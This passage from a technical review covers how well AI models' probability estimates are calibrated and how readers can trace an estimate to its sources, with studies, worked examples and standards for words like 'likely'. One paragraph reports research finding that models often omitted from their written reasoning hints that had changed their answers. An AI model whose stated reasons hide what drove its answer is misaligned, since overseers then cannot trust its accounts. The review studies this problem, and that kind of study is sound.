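This result shows a failure of discrimination. It doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, because a rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability. Still, no recalibration could make such ratings useful. If the model is right 20% of the time at every level of confidence, the best correction replaces every rating with 20%. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts considered feasible, so the questions did differ in a way that the models' ratings could have reflected. A laboratory could therefore ask its own scientists which predictions to take seriously.

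The models in SciPredict, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those in EDB-Bio, so newer models may judge themselves better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. For each of eight past data-science competitions, three models proposed and carried out changes to a working solution. Half of the 288 proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score for each proposal, and 269 proposals had usable results.

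Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49), and those from the worst, Kimi K3, for 13%. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the proposals. Its R² was 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Although all eight tasks belong to one field and use the same kind of code, a good result on one is little help in predicting the result on another.

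Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of changes. When a proposal improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a user sees only the prediction and has to estimate the real change from it. The slope for that estimate is the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61, which is 0.80. On average, the real change was only about 80% of the change that Opus 5.5 predicted, so a user who scaled the predictions up would make them worse.

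Halving GPT-4's predictions was the right correction for American survey experiments. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that a correction fitted in one field shouldn't be used in another without a check. Bansal and colleagues collected predicted scores rather than probabilities. Their "right direction 82% of the time" could be read as a probability of 0.82 that the next change goes as predicted, but that figure depends on their even mix of helpful and harmful proposals.

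### Predicting what experts believe

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels on 300 statements from IPCC reports and asked models to supply them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% right. Three people without expertise in climate science got 36.2%, and a small model trained on the other statements got 53.7%. Almost all the models overstated the experts' confidence, especially in findings the experts had labelled low or medium.

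With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% right. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to information matters more than reasoning. It may also mean that the model found the reports, which print the label next to each statement. Looking up the label would be a sensible way to answer the question, but it wouldn't work for a finding that no panel has assessed.

They also used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In both fields, letting the model reason at greater length made it more overconfident.

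This study measures agreement with experts, not whether the statements are true. "High confidence" in an IPCC report describes the quality of the evidence and how much scientists agree. A model could predict every label correctly and still be unable to give a calibrated probability that a substance causes cancer. For the drug developer's committee, the closest equivalent would be a model that predicts what a panel of toxicologists would say.

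The effect of reasoning also varies between tests, so a reasoning setting that helped on one kind of question may not help on another. More reasoning made the models in this study more overconfident, but in the machine-learning study it raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. In EDB-Bio, the version of Ibis0 that reasons before answering scored slightly worse than the version that answers immediately (0.207 against 0.193, where lower is better).

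### Confidence trained on mathematics

In the studies of small models described earlier, training on a proper score helped less on new subjects than on those used in training. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this in *CALIBER* by having the model give its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the training compares this second estimate with whether the answer was correct.

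They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on three other question sets. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA has general trivia, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong. The figure in brackets is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the model's actual accuracy on that set.

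| Questions | Calibration error, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | Brier score, 7B | Brier score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.130 (0.172) | 0.115 (0.150) |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.246 (0.236) | 0.205 (0.244) |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.173 (0.233) | 0.170 (0.245) |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.399 | 0.163 (0.048) | 0.214 (0.047) |

The larger model was as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, which is evidence that calibration can carry over to a new subject. On TriviaQA, both models' confidence was still clearly more informative than the average accuracy. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from about 80% to 5%. If the 7B model was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.296 means that its average stated confidence was about 35%, which is well below the level that suits mathematics but still far above its accuracy on SimpleQA.

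Finlay and colleagues also trained a second version with the two training targets swapped. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated than the original (an error of 0.024 against 0.028) and had a slightly better Brier score. On SimpleQA, however, its error was 0.529 against 0.296, and it was also worse on the other two sets. A developer with only the mathematics results would have had no reason to avoid the swapped version.

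All of this concerns confidence on questions with known answers. A model can learn from experience which trivia questions it tends to get wrong, but that gives it no obvious way to judge whether an untested compound is toxic.

### Calibrating without outcomes

A calibration method that needed no outcomes would be especially useful in a new field. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes one called BASC. It samples two answers from a model for each calibration question and records only whether they agree. It then fits a rising step function that predicts agreement from an existing score, such as the probability of the answer's tokens. For a new question, the model answers only once, and the function converts that answer's score into a confidence.

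A single agreement provides almost no information about one question, but if the model's answers agree on 70 of 100 questions with similar scores, it has about a 70% chance of repeating its answer on such questions. Zollo and colleagues tested the method on 36 combinations of nine models and five sets of mathematics, science and trivia questions, and it substantially improved calibration against the right answers.

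They also prove a guarantee, but it covers agreement and says nothing directly about truth. At any stated confidence, the calibration error against the right answers is at most the sum of two gaps:

- the gap between the stated confidence and the model's real rate of agreeing with itself
- the gap between that rate and how often the answers are right

More calibration questions shrink the first gap but don't affect the second, which can be detected only by comparing answers with outcomes. Suppose a model repeats its answer 80% of the time on questions about a new class of compounds but is right only 50% of the time. BASC would correctly learn to report 80%, which is 30 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy.

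The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same source. A company can meet this condition more easily in a new field than it could with Platt scaling, because it only has to collect questions from that field and ask the model each one twice. That would adapt the confidence to how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but it wouldn't supply the field's base rate.

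### How people extend trust from one task to another

People rarely have calibration results for the question in front of them, so they judge an AI system by what they have already seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this through what they call the human generalisation function, which describes how much seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes a person's belief that it will get another right.

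One study collected about 19,000 judgements from people about how ability on one question carries over to another, across 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but language models often failed to follow the pattern people expected. Such expectations are usually sound for other people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add fractions, but a language model may do the first and fail at the second.

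People use a model only where they expect it to work. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 600 correctly. After seeing some of each model's answers, users choose 200 questions for each. If the stronger model gets 120 of its 200 right and the weaker one gets 180, the weaker one is more reliable in use, although it answers fewer of the 1,000 questions correctly. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. An impressive answer encourages people to rely on the model for harder or less similar questions, some of which it gets wrong.

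*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) attributes some of these mistakes to people judging how hard a task is for an AI system by how hard it would be for a person. They therefore read too much into the system's successes on tasks people find hard and its failures on tasks people find easy. In a field experiment, users of a parenting-advice chatbot lost trust in it after answers that seemed less like what a person would say, even when those answers were no less useful as evidence of its quality.

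Neither study asked people about probabilities, but the same habit would explain why someone might accept a model's 90% estimate for liver toxicity because the model forecasts elections well. A person who judges political risks carefully may also be careful about other risks, because people can often tell when they know too little to judge well, as SciPredict's experts could but its models could not. A model's record on ForecastBench is therefore much weaker evidence about its toxicology estimates than a similar record would be for a careful human forecaster.

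People can also distrust a model without good reason. A toxicologist who sees a model fail at simple arithmetic may dismiss its ranking of compounds, although the ranking could be excellent. The arithmetic failure is weak evidence about the ranking, just as the election forecasts are weak evidence about the model's reliability in other domains.

### A test that would settle the question for a new field

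The experiments in EDB-Bio and SciPredict had all finished before the models made their predictions, and researchers chose the mix of questions. A stronger test would use experiments that have not yet been run, in a field where nobody has trained, tuned or tested the system. Before the first result, the researchers would publish the model version, the prompt, the list of experiments, the rule for deciding each outcome and the planned analysis. The list would include every experiment the laboratories intended to run, so that the base rate matched the field's.

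The system would have to beat a forecaster who always states that base rate, estimated from the laboratories' earlier results and fixed in advance. A convenient measure is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score / base-rate forecaster's Brier score)

A positive score means that the system predicts better than the base rate alone. The model from the start of this section, with its Brier score of 0.16 in a field where 5% of hypotheses are true, would have a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.0475, or about −2.4. The base-rate correction would raise its skill to about 0.10.

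The researchers should therefore register both the stated probabilities and the ones corrected for the new base rate. If the correction removes the error, the stated probabilities were wrong only because the base rate had changed. If the corrected probabilities are still miscalibrated, the evidence means something different in the new field, and AUROC would show whether the model still tends to rank true hypotheses above false ones.

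The number of forecasts needed depends on the base rate. In a field where half of the hypotheses are true, about 60 forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage of a model that ranks hypotheses as well as the one in this example (an AUROC of 0.80). Where 5% are true, it would take about 800 forecasts, even after the correction, because only about 40 would be for true hypotheses. An academic group could collect 800 forecasts within months in drug screening or gene editing, but not in a field that runs ten large trials a year.

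If a system proved well calibrated when tested in a new field, that would justify using it there. To learn whether good calibration in one field predicts good calibration in another, researchers would have to test many systems in several fields and check whether those that did well in the old fields also did well in the new ones.

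## What makes a probability a sourced estimate?

Testing an AI system's calibration in a new field can take hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes. A committee that must decide this month has none, but it can still ask where a probability came from. If the system puts the chance of liver damage at 18%, that figure may be based on a count of similar compounds, or the model may have generated it only because it was plausible text. The figure looks the same in a report either way, but the committee can check it only if it is based on a count.

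A sourced estimate is a probability that comes with its data, method, assumptions and record of accuracy, in enough detail for another person to check it. No published standard appears to define this for AI output, though several come close.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing AI models and datasets. The basic model template has eight fields, and a developer must fill in only the one that identifies the model. Evaluation results are optional, although a version for a particular discipline, such as medicine, could require them. The templates describe a model as a whole, so a developer could follow them fully without telling the committee where a particular probability of 18% came from.

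A 2007 directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, required US intelligence analysts to give sources for all significant information on which their estimates or confidence levels depended. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced it in 2015 with *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. A December 2024 supplement sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports and generative AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. Such a citation shows that a figure came from an AI system, but not what the system based it on.

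The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* doesn't accept generative AI tools as a source of evidence. Writers must verify the output and cite the sources they checked it against. The guide compares AI output to personal communication, which readers usually can't look up.

### A definition from risk assessment

Risk assessors have long had to show where their numbers come from, and their rules contain most of what we need to define a sourced estimate. In its guidance note on uncertainty, the IPCC asks authors to base each confidence label on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far it agrees. Where the evidence allows, authors add a probability in fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%. They also write a traceable account of how they got from the evidence to the finding, so a reader can follow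 a sentence in a summary back to the studies.

The IPCC has no equivalent for numbers from AI systems. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC still has to choose how to use AI in finding and assessing research. Al Khourdajie (2025) writes in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that the literature tools of the time could not assess a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings, both of which the guidance note requires.

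In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more compact scheme called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first four cover the figure, what it measures, its range and how reliable the analyst thinks it is. Pedigree is a grade for how the figure was produced. In a common version, analysts score it from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
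|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (how close the thing measured is to the thing of interest) | Exact measure | Well correlated | Not clearly related |
| Empirical basis | Large sample, measured directly | Modelled or derived data | Speculation |
| Method | Best available practice | Acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | No visible rigour |
| Validation | Compared with independent measurements of the same thing | Compared with measurements that are not independent | None |

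Rules for expert panels also require that outsiders be able to repeat the work. Under Roger Cooke's protocol, the experts' assessments and the calculations are open to review, and EFSA requires its assessors to document their process and evidence.

For an AI system's probability, these practices translate into four things that someone has to write down:

- the data, meaning the cases or studies behind the figure and the population they describe
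- the method that turned the data into a number, including the model's version and prompt
- the assumptions, such as that the new compound resembles the old ones
- the record of earlier figures produced in the same way, or a plain statement that there isn't one

A figure can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, but someone else can then find out why.

If a system has made thousands of good forecasts, it seems fair not to require a full explanation of each new one, provided the question is like those it has already answered. The record is then the main evidence for the estimate, so the account of data and method can be short, perhaps just the system's version, its prompt and the search results it used. The reader still needs to see which questions the record covers.

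### What each kind of source supports

An 18% probability of liver damage could have any of six things behind it, and each entitles the committee to believe something different.

| Behind the number | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A counted frequency in a named group | 18% of that group had the event | The new case may not belong to the group |
| A validated statistical model | About 18% of past cases with this figure had the event | The cases or the base rate may have changed |
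| A scored forecaster | Its figures on such questions have been about this accurate | This question may differ from the scored ones |
| A documented panel | These experts reached 18% from this evidence, for these reasons | They may share a mistake |
| A published figure that the model repeats | Somebody published 18% | Everything that could be wrong with the original |
| Only the model's output | This model gave 18% in reply to this prompt | Anything |

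A repeated figure is only as good as the original, so the committee has to find the original before it can place the figure in one of the other rows. Output with no basis may still turn out to be accurate. If someone scores enough of this output against outcomes, the model counts as a scored forecaster on questions of that kind.

### Why a citation beside the number is not enough

AI systems now often attach citations to their answers, which makes a figure look sourced. Al Khourdajie warns that these tools can misrepresent the works they cite, and that many work mainly from abstracts and catalogue data. The cited paper may therefore not contain the number, or may qualify it in a paragraph the tool never processed.

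Even if a cited source contains the number, it may describe other people or other compounds. Epic's published accuracy figures for its sepsis model came from other hospitals, so citing them would have misled doctors in Michigan.

The cited figure may also be a guess. Suppose an economist assumes, to illustrate a cost calculation, that 10% of drugs in a class harm the liver, and a review repeats the figure without saying it was an assumption. An AI system that cites the review has cited it correctly, but no data support the 10%. To catch this, a checker has to find the figure in the source, check what it measures, and follow the references back to the original count, calculation or judgement.

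### When several sources are one source

Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose the committee starts from a probability of 10%, or odds of 1:9, and three AI systems each report a study that would triple the odds on its own. If the three studies are independent, the odds rise 27-fold to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If all three systems found the same study, the odds rise only threefold to 1:3, a probability of 25%.

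Models repeat a figure accurately when they have one. As a control, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about situations where the prompt stated the rate, such as a 25% chance of admission to a graduate programme, and every model repeated the stated rate. If three systems retrieve the same review and all answer 15%, their agreement shows only that they repeated the review's figure accurately.

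A model that copies a market price likewise adds no evidence to the price, as the recomputed ForecastBench scores showed. Copying can also become circular when an AI system publishes an estimate, a news article quotes it without naming the system, and another system finds the article and reports the figure as independent support. Recording which documents came from AI systems, as the intelligence agencies now do, helps to prevent this, but only if everyone who passes the estimate on does it.

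### Whether the written reasons explain the number

Language models usually give reasons along with a probability, but those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the number. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. Newer models may do better.

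Even accurate reasons may fit many different probabilities. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) used models to predict from doctors' notes whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a lymphoma of the brain, the model listed the intensive chemotherapy, anaemia, stable test results and absence of infection, and gave a probability of 0.35. Those reasons would have fit 0.2 or 0.5 just as well. Models such as GPT-4.1-mini often gave 0.35 or 0.65 for quite different patients. The method may explain part of this repetition, because some prompts offered a choice of only seven phrases, and the researchers converted "somewhat unlikely" to 0.35 and "somewhat likely" to 0.65.

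The committee should therefore treat the written reasons as an argument. It can check whether each claim is true and whether the claims together support a probability near 18%. To find out whether a reason influenced the estimate, it can delete the relevant fact from the prompt and ask again in a new conversation. If the estimate stays the same, the model either didn't use that fact or could infer it from something else in the prompt.

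### Tests that need no known outcome

Deleting a fact is one of several tests a committee can run in an afternoon, long before anyone knows whether the compound is toxic.

The simplest check is to repeat the question and reword it. If the answers run from 10% to 30%, the committee shouldn't attach any meaning to the difference between 18% and 20%. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, raising the setting that controls randomness changed two models' average results by at most one point. Results varied much more between models (a spread of 7.2 points) than between languages (1.5 points), so it is worth asking more than one model.

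A probability should also move in the right direction when the evidence changes, as Lorenz and Fritz required of their simulated panels. Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario, for example saying that a founder had ten years of industry experience or none. The difference between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Without outcomes, nobody can say whether these differences are too large, but their direction is easier to judge. When Cho and Koshiyama strengthened the evidence step by step, five models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons.

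Removing evidence takes more care. Nan and colleagues point out that a model may overestimate a person's risk of disease merely because the prompt lists some information as "unknown". Using a typical value instead avoids this, but the test then compares that person with a typical one.

The order of the evidence shouldn't affect the final probability. Two independent results with likelihood ratios of 4 and ½ turn even odds into 2 to 1, or 67%, whichever comes first. A model that overreacts to each new result, as most models did on the EDB-Bio hypotheses, could easily reach a different probability when the order changes. Shuffling the same five results ten times and comparing the model's final probabilities would reveal this problem.

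The last test is coherence, meaning that related probabilities obey the rules of probability. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either, and the models Cho and Koshiyama tested broke this rule in at most 10% of English cases. They did much worse on the rule that the chances of success and failure must add up to 100%.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses and exercise routines. They asked each model for the probability of the good outcome and, in a separate prompt, for the probability of the bad one. If a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, 15 points are unaccounted for. Their score, called skew, is

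skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

which is the sum of the two answers minus 100. All 16 models were significantly off. Fourteen had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and two had negative ones, −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its estimates by only 3.6 points.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. The formula doesn't support that reading, because swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged.

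| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | −15 |
| 15 | 70 | −15 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |

The startup with a 70% chance of success and its mirror image both come out as "pessimistic". A model that gave 90% and 10% to a startup with even chances would be very optimistic but would score zero. The last row shows the averages for GPT-5.4-mini, which are above 50% for both outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model inflates both figures and isn't simply optimistic.

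Skew is still a good measure of incoherence. If a model gives 18% for liver damage and 70% for no damage, the second answer implies a 30% chance of damage, so the two estimates of damage fall on opposite sides of the committee's 20% threshold.

Forcing the answers to agree doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Nan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini both forms of a question and rescaled the answers to add up to one. Compared with asking once, this raised the AUROC for heart disease from 0.72 to 0.77 but lowered it for loan defaults from 0.63 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

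A model can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. If it weighs all the evidence perfectly but assumes the wrong base rate, its answers will be stable, respond correctly to evidence, stay the same regardless of order and add up to 100%. Failing a test is a good reason to distrust a number, but passing them all removes only some of the reasons for doubt.

### PRISM

If a model's reasons don't explain its probability, another option is to calculate a probability from the reasons. Nan and colleagues do this with a method called PRISM, which uses Shapley values. These divide a result fairly among the factors that produced it by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

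Suppose a model puts the chance that a compound causes liver damage at 12% with no further information, 27% if told the dose is high, 18% if told the compound contains a reactive group, and 73% if told both. On the log-odds scale, these are about −2, −1, −1.5 and 1. If the model is told the dose first, the dose adds 1 and the reactive group adds 2. If it is told about the group first, the group adds 0.5 and the dose adds 2.5. The averages are 1.75 for the dose and 1.25 for the group, which add up to the total rise of 3.

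PRISM shows the model two versions of a case, with and without one factor, and records the difference in log-odds. It repeats this with different random selections of the other factors and averages the results. It then adds every factor's contribution to a starting value and converts the total back into a probability. Nan and colleagues chose comparisons because language models tend to be better at comparing cases than at judging one case alone.

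In one example, the patient is an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure and heart disease. The model compares her with a 40-year-old reference man who has none of these risks. Her blood pressure adds 1.64 to the log-odds of a stroke, her age adds 1.17, smoking adds 0.85 and heart disease adds 0.66, while her sex subtracts 0.08. The total is 4.24, which multiplies the odds by about 69 and raises the probability from 1% to 41%.

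Anyone can now see what drives the estimate and dispute it, which is an improvement on a bare 41%. But the result depends heavily on the starting value.

| Starting probability | Where it comes from | Result for the same patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The model's average answer for the reference man | 6.5% |
| 1% | The value used in the example | 41% |
| 4.87% | The share of all patients in the dataset who had a stroke | 78% |

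The 4.87% is a poor starting value for a healthy man of 40, but an analyst in a hurry might well use it. PRISM's test results can't show which starting value is right, because they mostly measure ranking, which the starting value doesn't affect. At ranking, PRISM did about as well as averaging several direct answers, or somewhat better. With GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM's AUROC was 0.85 for predicting income, compared with 0.82 for averaging, and 0.81 for predicting strokes, compared with 0.82. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03. Nan and colleagues also report good calibration, provided the user picks a suitable starting value.

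PRISM doesn't explain the model's original answer either. For the lymphoma patient, the model's direct answer was 0.35 and PRISM's was 0.79. The patient did return to hospital, but one case proves little. PRISM's estimate is also flawed because the same summary, about a stable fourth round of chemotherapy, appears under two factors, contributing 0.10 under one and 0.83 under the other. Dropping the larger contribution would lower the estimate to about 0.62.

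PRISM supplies the method that a sourced estimate needs and exposes the assumptions. The data must come from elsewhere, because the contributions are still the model's own judgements.

### Tracing one estimate

Suppose an AI system estimates an 18% probability that the committee's compound will damage the liver in people, and supports the estimate with three citations and a paragraph of reasons. An analyst spends a day checking the estimate.

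The first citation is a review, which states that 15% of compounds in this chemical class damage the liver. That figure comes from an older study in which 6 of 40 compounds damaged the livers of rats. The second citation is an industry report that gives 15% and cites the review. The third explains how such compounds might harm liver cells but gives no rate. The analyst also asks another AI system, which answers 16% and cites the review. The support for these rates therefore all comes from one rat study of 40 compounds.

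The system attributes the extra three percentage points to a reactive group in the molecule. When the analyst deletes every mention of the group and runs the prompt twenty more times, the average stays at 18%. Rewording the question produces answers from 13% to 24%. When asked for the chance of no damage, the system gives 74%, which adds up to only 92% with the 18% chance of damage.

The analyst then grades the pedigree of the rat count and of the system's figure.

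| Criterion | "6 of 40", for this class in rats | "18%", for this compound in people |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 4 | 1 (rat livers are a weak guide to human ones) |
| Empirical basis | 3 (small sample, measured directly) | 2 (derived from the rat count) |
| Method | 3 | 0 (no reason found for the extra three points) |
| Validation | 0 | 0 |

Another analyst might change some of these scores by a point, but probably wouldn't reverse the comparison. The rat count is a sourced estimate about rats, but the 18% is not a sourced estimate about people. The 18% falls just below the committee's 20% threshold, so using it would mean skipping the safety study because of an unsupported two-point margin. Even the rat count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

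The older study names its 40 compounds, so the analyst looks them up and finds that 25 later went into human trials, where 7 damaged the liver. That is 28%, with a range of about 12% to 49%. Companies presumably dropped the compounds that looked most dangerous in rats, so the rate for an unscreened compound may be higher. At 28%, skipping the study has an expected loss of 1.4, which is more than the study's cost of 1, so the committee should pay for it.

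## How to report the number and what readers do with it

An analyst who has traced a probability to its source still has to present it to the people who decide. The toxicology analyst could write that 7 of 25 similar compounds (28%) damaged the liver in people, or that the new compound is "unlikely" to do so. Both statements are defensible, but a committee that pays for an extra safety study whenever the risk exceeds 20% would fund the study after reading the first and might be reassured by the second. Climate scientists, food safety assessors and intelligence analysts all define such words in written standards, but their definitions differ.

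### Three definitions of "likely"

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's scale. EFSA adapted it for food safety, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use EFSA's version. US intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203.

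| Term | IPCC | EFSA | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", while EFSA's ranges share only their endpoints.

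The differences matter to a committee with a 20% threshold. If the writer followed ICD 203, "unlikely to damage the liver" means a risk of at least 20%, so the committee should pay for the study. Under either of the other standards, the risk could be above or below the threshold.

Numbers avoid this problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution to the verbal terms when there is enough information. Hart and colleagues tell EFSA's communicators never to replace a number with a word. If communicators use both, the number should come first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because people reading English interpret the pair more consistently in that order.

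ICD 203 requires analysts to use its terms but doesn't require them to print the percentages. An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, estimates that very few of them used the directive's framework. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely" because they find these words more effective than percentages. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that readers can't assume a writer had the official table in mind.

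### Why the evidence needs its own statement

Two compounds can have the same probability of liver damage and still call for different actions. Suppose compound A has a 15% risk, based on hundreds of closely related compounds. Compound B also has a 15% risk, but because experts think there is a two-in-three chance that its true risk is 5% and a one-in-three chance that it is 35%.

The extra study costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5. Skipping it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for either compound, so a committee that has to decide today should skip both studies. But suppose someone could first find out which risk compound B really has. The committee would skip the study at 5%, with an expected loss of 0.25, and pay 1 for it at 35%. The average cost would be

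(2/3 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.5

Finding out would therefore save 0.25 on average. A check that costs less than this is worth doing for compound B but would be useless for compound A, whose risk is already known. The 15% figure doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the committee also needs a statement about the evidence.

The IPCC keeps likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine these into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities and tell authors to give the likelihood of an event only when confidence in it is high or very high. An IPCC "likely" therefore comes with some assurance about the evidence, whereas a language model can write "likely" without anyone having checked the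 evidence.

ODNI also separates confidence levels from likelihoods, and forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence. Some readers would take a combined statement such as "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely. EFSA instead tries to express as much of the uncertainty as possible in the probability itself.

Grading the evidence has its own problems. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports that critics found that authors had applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The National Intelligence University reports that analysts and agencies also used the confidence levels in the 2007 version of ICD 203 inconsistently, because the directive never defined them. The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on but doesn't define the levels either.

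If a language model's answer about liver damage comes with "90% confidence", a reader could take the figure as the chance of liver damage, the chance that the answer is right, or a rating of the evidence. Reports on an AI system's estimate should therefore avoid the word "confidence". They can state the probability of the event and then describe the evidence, for example as "human results for 25 similar compounds, 7 of them harmful".

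### What models mean by "likely"

Many AI systems write their own summaries, so the probability word a reader sees often comes from the model. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024, since published in *npj Complexity*), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared the probabilities that people and models assign to 17 expressions such as "probable" and "little chance". Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account from the researchers' university, reports that the models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. Agreement was closest on extreme terms such as "almost certain".

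The direction of the error depends on whether the person or the model wrote the word, so no single correction works for both. If GPT-4 uses "likely" for a probability of 80%, a person will probably read it as about 67%. If a toxicologist writes "likely" and GPT-4 converts it into a number for a risk model, an intended 67% may become 80%. The study tested how models read these words, and they may use them differently when writing.

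Newer models show a similar pattern. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) gave 11 terms to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages pooled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

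If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models but only 85 for people. "Harm is unlikely" and "safety is likely" therefore aren't equivalent to human readers, and a model that swaps one for the other when rewriting a sentence may change the message.

Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test that any company could copy. They gave each model a probability and asked for a word that matched it. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the model what probability the word meant. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

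A model also has to describe how uncertain a prediction is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this with simulated predictions, each a list of 100 probabilities such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The lists differed in their central value and in how tightly the probabilities clustered around it. For each list, the models had to choose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The settings ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations.

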